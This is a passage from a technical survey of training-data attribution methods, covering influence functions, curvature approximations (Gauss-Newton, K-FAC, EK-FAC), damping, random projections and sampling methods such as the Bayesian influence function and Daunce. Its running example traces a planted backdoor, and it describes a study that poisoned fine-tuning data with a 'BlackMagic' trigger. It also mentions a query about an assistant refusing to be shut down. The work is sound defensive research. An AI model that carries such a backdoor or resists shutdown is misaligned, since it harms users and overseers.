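A training example's score is positive if learning the correct answers makes the example less probable, meaning that it conflicts with those answers. When each posterior shrinks to a point and the update is a single curvature-scaled gradient step, the score reduces to the influence function, apart from its sign. The main version of the method uses a Laplace posterior. In the reported experiments, it found harmful examples better than earlier methods on data with wrong labels and corrupted inputs.

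The following table shows each score for the nine poisons and the correction. In the last row, the failure set is one triggered input with the right answer, 0.

| Score | Each poison | The correction |
|---|---|---|
| True change in the weight on deletion | −0.018 | +0.082 |
| Influence function | −0.017 | +0.074 |
| Information loss | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Relative influence, as a cosine | +1 | −1 |
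| Tanno and colleagues' score | +0.011 | −0.057 |

The correction has by far the largest absolute influence because the model fits it worst. A developer who ranked examples by absolute influence would therefore delete the one example that was suppressing the backdoor. Information loss could still be used to shortlist examples relevant to the trigger, as long as the developer then uses a signed score to choose which of them to delete.

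## Gauss-Newton curvature at the scale of neural networks

Apart from plain gradient similarity, almost every score described so far needs the inverse of the curvature $H$. With one parameter, applying the inverse meant dividing by 10. For a model with eight billion parameters, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) has one entry for every pair of parameters, or $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. At two bytes each, they would take up 128 million terabytes.

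A neural network's Hessian often has no usable inverse, so a bigger computer would not be enough. Suppose the response to the trigger is the product of two weights, $w_1w_2$, as when a signal passes through two layers. We train on one poison with target 1, using squared-error loss and no prior. Any two weights whose product is 1 fit it perfectly, so the best solutions form a curved valley. At $w_1=w_2=1$, the curvature is 2 in the direction where both weights rise together and exactly 0 in the direction where one rises as the other falls, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. At $w_1=w_2=0.5$, before training has finished, the curvatures in those two directions are −0.25 and 0.75. A Gaussian cannot have a precision of −0.25, because its density would grow without limit away from the centre.

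Large networks have both problems. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that influence functions are undefined for deep networks because the networks' Hessians are singular (they have no inverse). *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum, so some curvatures may be negative.

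### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The Hessian has two sources of curvature, the loss and the network itself. Write $f_k(x_i;\theta)$ for the network's $k$-th output on example $i$, $J_i$ for the matrix of first derivatives of those outputs, and $\Lambda_i$ for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. With a Gaussian prior of precision $\delta$,

$$H=\sum_i J_i^\top\Lambda_i J_i+\sum_i\sum_k e_{ik}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_k(x_i;\hat\theta)+\delta I ,$$

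where $e_{ik}$ is the prediction error on output $k$. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the first sum. Stacking the examples gives the usual form of the approximation, $H\approx J^\top\Lambda J+\delta I$, which drops the second sum.

The negative curvature comes from the second sum, which Gauss-Newton drops. In the two-weight network at $w_1=w_2=0.5$, the Gauss-Newton curvatures are 0.5 and 0 instead of −0.25 and 0.75. The second sum is zero when the network fits every example perfectly or when its outputs are linear in the parameters. $G$ is therefore the exact curvature of the linearised network that Tailor and colleagues use for information loss.

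For a softmax output, which turns logits into probabilities $\pi_i$, differentiating the cross-entropy loss twice gives

$$\Lambda_i=\operatorname{diag}(\pi_i)-\pi_i\pi_i^\top .$$

For any vector $z$, $z^\top\Lambda_i z$ is the variance of an entry of $z$ drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. Variances are never negative, so $G$ has no negative curvature. Examples that the model predicts confidently add very little curvature. With two possible answers, the diagonal entries of $\Lambda_i$ are 0.09 when the model gives one answer a probability of 0.9, and about 0.001 when that probability is 0.999.

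The Fisher information matrix is the average outer product of the gradient with itself when the labels are sampled from the model's own predictions. For a softmax, the gradient with respect to the logits is $\pi_i$ minus the one-hot vector of the sampled label. The covariance of that vector is $\Lambda_i$, so the Fisher matrix (summed over examples) equals $G$. The same is true whenever the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family, which includes squared error with Gaussian noise. Programs can therefore estimate $G$ from ordinary gradients by sampling labels from the model's predictions.

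The empirical Fisher matrix uses the training labels instead, which saves a pass through the network but can give a very different result. In the nine-poison model, each poison adds 1 to $G$ but only 0.01 to the empirical Fisher matrix, because its gradient is −0.1. A mislabelled example with an error of 1 would add as much to it as a hundred poisons. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture second-order information, and argues that practical models are unlikely to meet the conditions under which it would.

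### How damping can reorder a ranking

Damping adds a constant $\delta$ to the curvature in every direction, as a Gaussian prior of precision $\delta$ does. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) shows that a direction with curvature $\lambda$ keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\delta)$ of its undamped contribution to the influence. This fraction is close to 1 when $\lambda$ is much larger than $\delta$ and close to 0 when $\lambda$ is much smaller.

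Suppose a model has curvature 10 in a steep direction and 0.001 in a flat one, and a query's gradient is 1 in both. Example A has a gradient of 2 in the steep direction only, and example B has a gradient of 0.01 in the flat direction only. Their influences are $2/(10+\delta)$ and $0.01/(0.001+\delta)$.

| Damping $\delta$ | Standard deviation of the prior | Influence of A | Influence of B | Ranked first |
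|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.200 | 9.09 | B |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.909 | B |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.198 | 0.099 | A |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.100 | 0.001 | A |

The order flips at a damping of about 0.05. The data barely constrain the flat direction, so under a wide prior a small push from B can move the parameters a long way. A narrow prior keeps the parameters from moving far, so the ranking approaches plain gradient similarity, which ranks A above B by 200 to 1.

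In a true posterior, $\delta$ would be the precision of the prior used in training, for example the strength of a penalty on large weights. Attribution papers usually treat it as a setting to tune. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue (its average curvature), and *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) still uses that rule. In the example, the rule gives $\delta=0.5$, which reduces the flat direction's contribution to 0.2% of its undamped value and puts A far ahead of B.

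It is easy to choose the wrong damping by overlooking how the loss is scaled. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, warn that software often mixes the loss with the factor used to sum or average it. If a program averages the loss over 5,000 examples, the curvature is 5,000 times smaller than for the summed loss, so a damping of 0.1 has the same effect as a damping of 500 on the sum.

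### What damping does to the singular-Hessian objection

For any positive $\delta$, $G+\delta I$ has an inverse, so the influence is defined. Damping also changes what the influence estimates because, as Kreer and colleagues point out, it is equivalent to adding a penalty on the distance from the trained weights. This penalty is added only after training and is centred on the trained weights, whereas a prior used in training is usually centred on zero.

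Grosse and colleagues accept the change and use a target that fits it, the proximal Bregman response function. This describes how the parameters respond when one example's weight changes while a penalty keeps the model close to its current parameters and outputs. They expect it to miss large reorganisations of the network during training. A backdoor that forms this way could therefore be hard to trace even with exact damped influence functions.

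Damping also doesn't correct the shape of the posterior. In the two-weight network at $w_1=w_2=1$, a damping of 0.01 gives the Laplace posterior a standard deviation of 10 along the flat direction. The Gaussian doesn't follow the bend in the low-loss valley, so one standard deviation along this direction, the product $w_1w_2$ is −49 instead of 1. The linearised network still predicts 1 there, which is a good reason to pair Gauss-Newton curvature with linearised outputs. Kreer and colleagues instead sample models near the trained one, which avoids inverting the curvature matrix.

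### From one layer to Kronecker factors

Even $G$ is far too large to store for a big network, so every practical method discards part of it. The option that takes the least computation is to treat all layers but the last as fixed. With softmax outputs, this reduces the model to logistic regression on the network's internal features, for which the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian are equal. But this ignores how the training data shaped the earlier layers, and according to Choe and colleagues, later work found that a subset of layers does not capture an example's overall influence.

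Accuracy falls less when a smaller share of the parameters is left out. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports a test on a small transformer in which ignoring the attention layers, which held a quarter of the analysed parameters, lowered the accuracy of the influence estimates from 0.612 to 0.523.

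A diagonal approximation covers every layer but keeps only one curvature per weight, so it discards how weights compensate for each other. At $w_1=w_2=1$, the two-weight network has a diagonal of 1 and 1, so the approximation gives a curvature of 1 in every direction, although the true curvature is 2 in one direction and 0 in another.

Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced K-FAC, which keeps many of these links at a modest cost. It treats the layers as independent. Within a layer, the gradient of the weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its output. K-FAC assumes that $a$ and $s$ are independent, so the layer's average curvature factorises:

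$$\mathbb E[aa^\top\otimes ss^\top]\;\approx\;\mathbb E[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb E[ss^\top].$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs requires inverting only two $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrices.

The independence assumption can fail badly for a trigger. If a weight's input $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its output are both 1 on the tenth of the data that contains the trigger and 0 elsewhere, the average of $a^2s^2$ is 0.1. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$ and gets 0.01, which underestimates the curvature tenfold.

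The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, fixes errors of this kind. It keeps the perpendicular directions that K-FAC finds but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct 0.1 here. It does not correct the directions if they are wrong. Kreer and colleagues call this a structural bias because fitting the factors on more data does not remove it.

### EK-FAC on large language models

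EK-FAC has a fit phase, which runs once per model, and a score phase, which runs once per query. The fit phase runs training text through the network, samples labels from the model's predictions, and averages $aa^\top$ and $ss^\top$ for each layer. It then finds the eigenvectors of both averages and makes a second pass to measure the curvature along each combined direction. The score phase computes $(G+\delta I)^{-1}\nabla B$ and takes its inner product with the gradient of every candidate training example.

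In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used Gauss-Newton curvature to scale influence functions from vision models with 300 million parameters to language models with up to 52 billion. They computed influence only through the multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. One query was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew not to leave.

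"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" tested EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function, not against retraining. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, an iterative solver that was orders of magnitude slower for several queries, and both did better than a gradient dot product. The largest model in these tests had 810 million parameters.

Once the factors are fitted, most of the remaining compute goes to the training gradients. Computing them for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues either kept the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, or scanned about ten million unfiltered sequences for many queries at once. Word filtering would work poorly on data like Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers, which share no words with the German answers that training on them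 produces. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours on an A100 graphics processor to score a billion tokens for 256 queries on an eight-billion-parameter model.

### Adapters, projections and solvers

Another way to shrink the problem is to use fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. A rank-16 adapter for a $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix has 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Laplace-LoRA places a Laplace posterior over the adapter weights alone, usually with Kronecker-factored curvature. Its original purpose was to make a fine-tuned model's confidence more reliable, not to trace training data.

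If the developer fine-tuned only the adapters, a posterior restricted to them covers every weight that fine-tuning could have changed, but it cannot trace a behaviour back to pretraining data. Each adapter is a product of two thin matrices, and doubling one while halving the other leaves the model unchanged, as in the two-weight network, which is the smallest case. The Hessian is therefore singular wherever the adapters fit the data without a prior, so Laplace-LoRA needs a prior as much as any other Laplace posterior does.

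Random projection keeps all the parameters but compresses their gradients. With a projection matrix $R$, the influence becomes

$$(R\nabla B)^\top\,(RGR^\top+\delta I)^{-1}\,(Rg_i).$$

The projection discards everything outside the span of the rows of $R$, but the small matrix in the middle needs no Kronecker assumption. TRAK uses a projection of this kind. For an eight-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 rows, an ordinary projection matrix would occupy 128 terabytes. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, reduces the memory needed for the projection to about one gigabyte by projecting each layer's inputs and output gradients separately before multiplying them.

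The compressed gradients are small enough to save to disk. LoGra scored 79,004 pairs of queries and training examples per second, against 12.2 for EK-FAC, which had to recompute the gradients. However, LoGra needed 3.5 terabytes of storage, while EK-FAC needed 89 gigabytes. In small retraining tests, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC but more accurate than TRAK, gradient dot products and representation similarity. The one-bit method of 2026 rescales the gradients with EK-FAC and then compresses them further, to one bit per coordinate. On the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it outperformed other one-bit projections.

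Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that a projection that preserves distances can still distort an inverse. In the model with curvatures 10 and 0.001, mixing 1% of the steep direction into the flat one barely changes any distance. But it adds $10\times0.01^2=0.001$ to the flat curvature, doubling it and halving its undamped inverse.

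Iterative solvers start from the query's gradient and repeatedly multiply by $G+\delta I$, which a program can do without storing the matrix. Given enough steps, they reach the correct damped inverse, but each query may take thousands. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ acts like extra damping of $1/(\alpha T)$. If the largest curvature is 10, the step size must be below 0.1, so even after 1,000 steps the extra damping is at least 0.01, ten times the flat curvature of 0.001.

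The paper's method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to rescale each step, so that flat directions converge almost as fast as steep ones. It starts from the EK-FAC estimate and usually needed fewer than 200 steps to correct it.

The next table compares the storage for a single $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ weight matrix.

| Approximation | Numbers stored | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton, one layer at a time | 280 trillion | Links between layers |
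| Diagonal | 17 million | All links between weights |
| K-FAC | 34 million | Links between layers, and between inputs and output gradients |
| EK-FAC | 50 million | As K-FAC, but with corrected curvature along each direction |
| Full matrix for a rank-16 adapter | 17 billion | All weights outside the adapter |
| LoGra with 64 × 64 coordinates | 17 million | Everything outside the projection |
| Iterative solver | 17 million per query | Nothing, if it runs for long enough |

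### What better curvature buys

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) varied only the curvature approximation. They trained small networks on $8\times8$ images of digits, with about 5,000 retraining runs for each setting. More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The Hessian did best, with Gauss-Newton close behind, followed by Gauss-Newton with independent layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

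The largest approximation errors did not always do the most damage. In an eight-layer network, Hong and colleagues split the total loss of accuracy between the Hessian and K-FAC into steps:

| Step | Share of approximation error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of approximation error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
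| Treating layers as independent | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| To EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

After ten epochs (passes through the data), replacing the Hessian with Gauss-Newton caused most of the LDS loss, even though it added little error. This is a concern for language models, which are often trained for only one or a few epochs. But the networks were tiny, and Hong and colleagues discarded near-zero curvatures instead of damping them, so each approximation's share of the loss may be quite different in practice.

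Wang and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-2. ASTRA raised the LDS in almost every setting, and in many it reached around 0.5 for a single model. The largest gain was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where EK-FAC makes extra assumptions. Its LDS rose from 0.25 to 0.6 when scores were averaged over several training runs.

They also recomputed the influences using only the steeper directions, and the LDS fell substantially. Choe and colleagues found that on two image datasets LoGra did better when it kept the steepest directions than when it chose directions at random. This does not show that flat directions can be dropped without harm, because a random projection loses flat directions too. Flat directions probably matter for backdoors, because a rare trigger gets its curvature from only a few examples.

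Other evidence suggests that EK-FAC is already accurate enough. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports that, in small controlled tests, EK-FAC had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to 0.9996 with explicitly computed curvature. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because a cosine mostly reflects the largest components and can stay high even when the small ones are wrong.

For language models, the benefit of using curvature is clearer than the benefit of any particular refinement. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that show a given grammatical pattern or fact, then tested whether three methods could find those sentences. K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the gradients themselves, was best on facts. Gradient similarity, which uses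 no curvature, was consistently the weakest. The eigenvalue correction brought no clear improvement, unlike in the digit experiments. They used compressed gradients and one training run per model, so small differences could be noise.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on factual data by removing the documents each method ranked highest and retraining. Accuracy fell by 7% when a gradient dot product ranked the documents and by 30% when EK-FAC did. Changing the loss used for the gradients and counting only each document's top-scoring tokens increased these drops to 23% and 46%. Curvature therefore added 23 points with or without these changes, and the changes added 16 points with either method.

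Repeated examples were still harder to find when the method used curvature. When Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts and increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. A more accurate inverse might not help much, because copies dilute each other's influence even when the curvature is exact.

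## Estimating influence by sampling models instead of inverting curvature

Curvature methods calculate how the parameters would move if a training example were removed. Sampling methods draw many models from the posterior and check which examples' losses rise and fall together across them. If the models that do well on a training example also do well on the query, giving that example more weight in training should also lower the loss on the query. This avoids inverting the curvature matrix, and once the models are sampled, computing the scores requires only losses, not a gradient for each example.

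### A covariance in place of an inverse

Give each example a weight $\omega_i$, so that the posterior is proportional to $p(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i\omega_i\ell_i(\theta)}$. The average of the behaviour measure over this posterior is

$$\mathbb E_\omega[B]=\frac{\int B(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i\omega_i\ell_i(\theta)}\,d\theta}{\int p(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i\omega_i\ell_i(\theta)}\,d\theta}.$$

Differentiating the numerator with respect to $\omega_i$ brings down a factor of $-\ell_i$, which contributes $-\mathbb E[B\,\ell_i]$. Differentiating the denominator contributes $+\mathbb E[B]\,\mathbb E[\ell_i]$. At the original weights, the sum is

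$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E_\omega[B]}{\partial\omega_i}\bigg|_{\omega=1}=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,B).$$

*Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) proves a general version of the identity under mild conditions and cites variants going back to 1986. The identity doesn't require $B$ to be differentiable in the parameters, so in principle $B$ could be a yes-or-no judgement of whether a sampled model gives the bad answer.

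Deleting an example lowers its weight by 1, so the first-order prediction for deletion is $+\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,B)$. In the nine-poison model, the covariance between $w$ and one poison's loss is −0.01, which exactly matches the influence function. Because the covariance gives only a first-order estimate, it predicts a change of −0.09 for deleting all nine poisons, as before, while the true change is −0.9. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) gives the next term, which captures interactions between pairs of examples and can also be estimated from posterior samples. Adding it improves the prediction to −0.171, still less than a fifth of the true change.

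Under a Laplace posterior, the covariance has two leading terms:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,B)\;\approx\;\nabla B^\top H^{-1}g_i+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big(H_B\,H^{-1}H_i\,H^{-1}\big),$$

where $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $B$. The first term comes from the slopes of the two functions and is the influence function. If $H$ includes a damping constant, it is the damped influence function. The second term comes from their curvatures, and it shrinks faster as the dataset grows.

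The second term can still be larger for a backdoor that the model has learned well. If $B$ is the loss on the wrong answer, the first term for one of the nine poisons is 0.001 and the second is 0.005. A poison that the model fitted perfectly would have a gradient of zero, and so no influence, but its covariance with the query's loss would still be positive.

A drawback of the extra term is that it ignores labels, much as information loss does. With nine poisons and one correction, the covariance is +0.007 for each poison and −0.009 for the correction, so the signs are right. But if the variance of the samples were above 0.30 instead of 0.09, the correction would have a positive covariance and look like another poison. This cannot happen in this model if $B$ is the output $w$, because the output has no curvature.

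### The local Bayesian influence function

Nobody can sample from the whole posterior of a large network, and a developer usually wants to know about one trained model anyway. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a Gaussian anchor of precision $\gamma$ centred on the trained parameters:

$$p_\gamma(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Big).$$

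The covariance under this distribution is the local Bayesian influence function, or BIF. To first order, it equals the damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping.

They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with added noise. Starting from the trained model, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\bar g_t+\gamma(\theta_t-\hat\theta)\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\epsilon I),$$

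where $\bar g_t$ is the average gradient over a small random batch, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $n$ is the number of training examples. The gradient pulls the model towards low loss, the anchor pulls it back to where it started, and the noise keeps it moving. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how much the data count compared with the noise.

After each step, the program records the loss of every training example and every query. The sequence of losses for one example is its loss trace. Four draws might look like this:

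| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Covariance with query | Correlation with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | | |
| Poison | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.037 | 0.93 |
| Clean example | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.003 | −0.27 |

A few examples whose losses vary widely can dominate a ranking by covariance. Correlation divides out this variability, as relative influence does for influence functions. Kreer and colleagues use correlation when they inspect individual examples. The same traces can also link single tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, the strongest correlations were between words and their translations ("She" and "elle") and between numerals and their spellings. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* applies the covariance to test inputs instead of training data to catch triggers at run time.

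### Results against retraining

The main test used CIFAR-10 and an image network with about two million parameters. Kreer and colleagues retrained the network on 100 random subsets of the data and repeated the experiment with five seeds. The BIF's LDS was close to that of EK-FAC, the Kronecker-factored curvature method. It was slightly higher on small datasets and slightly lower on large ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both methods did better than gradient similarity and TRAK, although TRAK normally averages over several models and here had only one. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

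These scores varied a lot between seeds, and those of the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture what removing an example does. They also compute the LDS differently from Park and colleagues, correlating predicted and actual losses across queries for each retrained model, rather than across retrained models for each query. A method could therefore raise its score by predicting which images are hard, without identifying which training data matter for them.

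The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, using 4,096 training sequences and 100 retrained models. The BIF had an LDS of 0.110, the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. EK-FAC scored 0.221, and plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, scored 0.198. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect to close it, but this is so far the only retraining test of the BIF on a language model.

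The main argument for using the BIF on large models is its speed. On the largest Pythia models tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, it scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, with the same peak GPU memory. Most of the difference comes from EK-FAC's fit phase, which ran on a million examples. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain models of this size, so the comparison covers running time but not accuracy.

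The advantage also depends on how much data there is to score. EK-FAC can reuse its fit for later queries, while the BIF runs every training example through the network at every draw. For the 5,000-example science data with the planted backdoor, 2,000 draws would take ten million forward passes. Scoring every example this way is practical for a fine-tuning set but not for a pretraining corpus. In their conference slides, Kreer and colleagues give the method's current limits as about three billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

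### What the sampler gets wrong

A sampler's error should shrink with more draws, unlike the structural bias of K-FAC and EK-FAC, but only if the draws come from the intended distribution. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains why nobody can guarantee this for neural networks. The standard proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient doesn't grow too fast far from the minimum. In the two-weight network, the loss contains the term $w_1^2w_2^2$, so its gradient grows with the cube of the distance. An earlier theorem shows that the full-batch version of SGLD diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

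One benchmark tested samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Mathematicians can calculate how fast the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks in these networks as the loss threshold falls, and a good sampler should recover that rate. Plain SGLD could estimate the rate correctly on average, but only at step sizes where a significant share of the runs broke down. A version that rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient, as the optimiser RMSProp does, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. On a small language model, plain SGLD with too large a step could return plausible but wrong estimates without any warning, while the rescaled version failed visibly. Kreer and colleagues also found that rescaled samplers worked better. The benchmark tests only the local shape of the posterior, not the covariances between examples that attribution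 needs.

Even a perfect sampler would give different influences for different values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, because these settings help define the posterior. In the CIFAR-10 test, Kreer and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 200, as if there were only 200 training images instead of 47,500, and $\gamma$ to 10,000. This is equivalent to a damping of $10{,}000/200=50$ on the scale of the average loss, so, to first order, any direction with a curvature below 50 contributes less than half of its undamped influence. For Pythia-14M, the corresponding damping was 62.5. Damping this strong may make the ranking closer to gradient similarity than the derivation suggests, although the BIF still did better than gradient similarity on CIFAR-10.

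On CIFAR-10, the LDS stayed stable across settings as long as the loss traces had settled. On Pythia-14M it was sensitive to them.

The settings might also explain why the BIF rarely found strongly harmful images and sometimes disagreed with EK-FAC about whether an image was helpful or harmful. For a picture of a lemon, the BIF scored oranges as helpful and EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both are right at different resolutions, since oranges help a model to recognise fruit but make it harder to pick out lemons. The second term of the covariance, which does not depend on the labels, would produce the same pattern whenever the samples spread widely.

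### Daunce: fine-tuning a crowd of copies

*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gets its models by fine-tuning instead of a random walk. It briefly fine-tunes $K$ copies of the model, each on a random subset of the training data with a random push added along each example's gradient. It then scores a training example by the covariance or correlation between its loss and the query's loss across the copies.

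To first order, each copy moves by $H^{-1}\sum_i s_i g_i$, where $s_i$ is a random number between −1 and 1. Across many copies, the covariance of the parameters is then proportional to

$$H^{-1}FH^{-1},\qquad F=\sum_i g_i g_i^\top .$$

If $F$ equals $H$, this is $H^{-1}$ and the score is an influence function. Pan and colleagues assume that the two are equal, but $F$ is the empirical Fisher matrix, to which well-fitted examples add very little. The copies therefore hardly vary in directions that the model has fitted well, including the direction of a well-learned backdoor. Using correlations should partly offset this.

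On CIFAR-10 with 200 copies, Daunce had an LDS of 0.130 with correlation and 0.124 with covariance. It did better than TRAK and LoGra and about as well as EK-FAC. Two variants that imitate other curvature matrices scored between 0.081 and 0.126. Most of the gain came from the first few dozen copies.

Pan and colleagues also ran removal-and-retraining tests on language models, using 100 copies of each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 maths examples, deleted between 500 and 3,000 of the examples each method ranked highest, and retrained. Deleting the examples ranked highest by Daunce lowered test accuracy more than deleting those ranked highest by LoGra. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 20,000 instruction-following examples, Daunce was slightly behind when they deleted 5,000 examples. It was clearly ahead at larger deletions, up to 17,500, though by then they had removed most of the training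 set.

Daunce can also work on models whose weights are secret. It needs only a service that fine-tunes a model on chosen data and returns the probabilities of its outputs, if the random push is left out. OpenAI offers such a service, so Pan and colleagues tried Daunce on GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. They took 5,000 multiple-choice examples and planted a backdoor in 500 of them by inserting "BlackMagic" in the question and replacing the answer with a fixed refusal. They then made 50 altered versions of each model, using 512 examples for each. For queries that set off the refusal, the top-ranked training examples consistently included backdoored ones.

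In this case study, Pan and colleagues show a few randomly chosen queries with their top matches, but they give no precision or recall and do not retrain the model without the flagged examples. The case was also easy. All 500 poisons shared a rare word and an identical answer, so a text search would have found them.

### What influence functions estimate when training is random

Retraining without an example can give a different model for each random seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each training run as a draw from a distribution over models, and studies how deleting data changes that distribution. Deletion could change the average of the behaviour measure, its variance, or the whole shape of its distribution. In a small regression example, the deletion that changed the distribution most made the predictions much more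 variable but hardly moved their average. Deleting a different point moved the average most.

According to them, influence functions approximate a draw from the distribution of models trained without example $i$ by adding $H^{-1}g_i$ to the parameters of a trained model. The result doesn't predict what the same random seed would have produced, because even a tiny change in the data can lead training to a different solution.

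Two theorems support this, and neither requires a single best solution. The first concerns unrolled differentiation, which tracks an example's effect through every step of training. If training runs long enough, with shrinking step sizes, and settles at a local minimum, the tracked effect converges to the influence function plus a part that lies in directions where the loss is flat. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, that part was negligible, and the two estimates reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. The second theorem models trained networks as samples from a low-temperature posterior. Among small, smooth shifts of the parameters, the shift given by the influence function then brings the original distribution closest to the one without the example. Both theorems concern small changes in an example's weight, so they don't cover deleting every copy of a poisoned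 example.

Earlier researchers found almost no correlation between the effects influence functions predicted and the actual effects of retraining without one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this was due to noise in the comparison, not a flaw in the method. They also found a correlation close to zero for individual runs, but the predicted and actual effects matched closely after averaging over many seeds. Averaging also helped them improve an image classifier by deleting 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy rose more when they chose the images by average predicted effect over ten seeds than when they chose them separately for each seed.

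The BIF is one version of this approach, using the posterior in place of the distribution over training runs. But the anchor keeps the BIF's samples close to one trained model, whereas a developer who deletes data and retrains may get a very different model.

### What a single Gaussian misses

In the two-weight network, moving one standard deviation along the flat direction of the Laplace posterior gave weights whose product was −49 instead of 1. That model has a loss of 1,250, so an accurate sampler would almost never visit it. Its draws would follow the curved valley of low loss.

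Samples can also come from more than one kind of solution. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, consider a posterior split between two phases, $U$ and $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The total covariance is the average covariance within each phase plus

$$\pi_U\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{q,U}-\mu_{q,V}),$$

where $\mu$ is the average loss of the example or the query in that phase. Suppose that models with a backdoor have a loss of 0.1 on both a poison and the query, and models without it have a loss of 2.3 on both. If the two kinds are equally likely, this term is 1.21. If 99% of the models have the backdoor, it is only 0.048. A Gaussian centred on the trained model leaves it out altogether, and so does a short, tightly anchored chain that never leaves the first kind.

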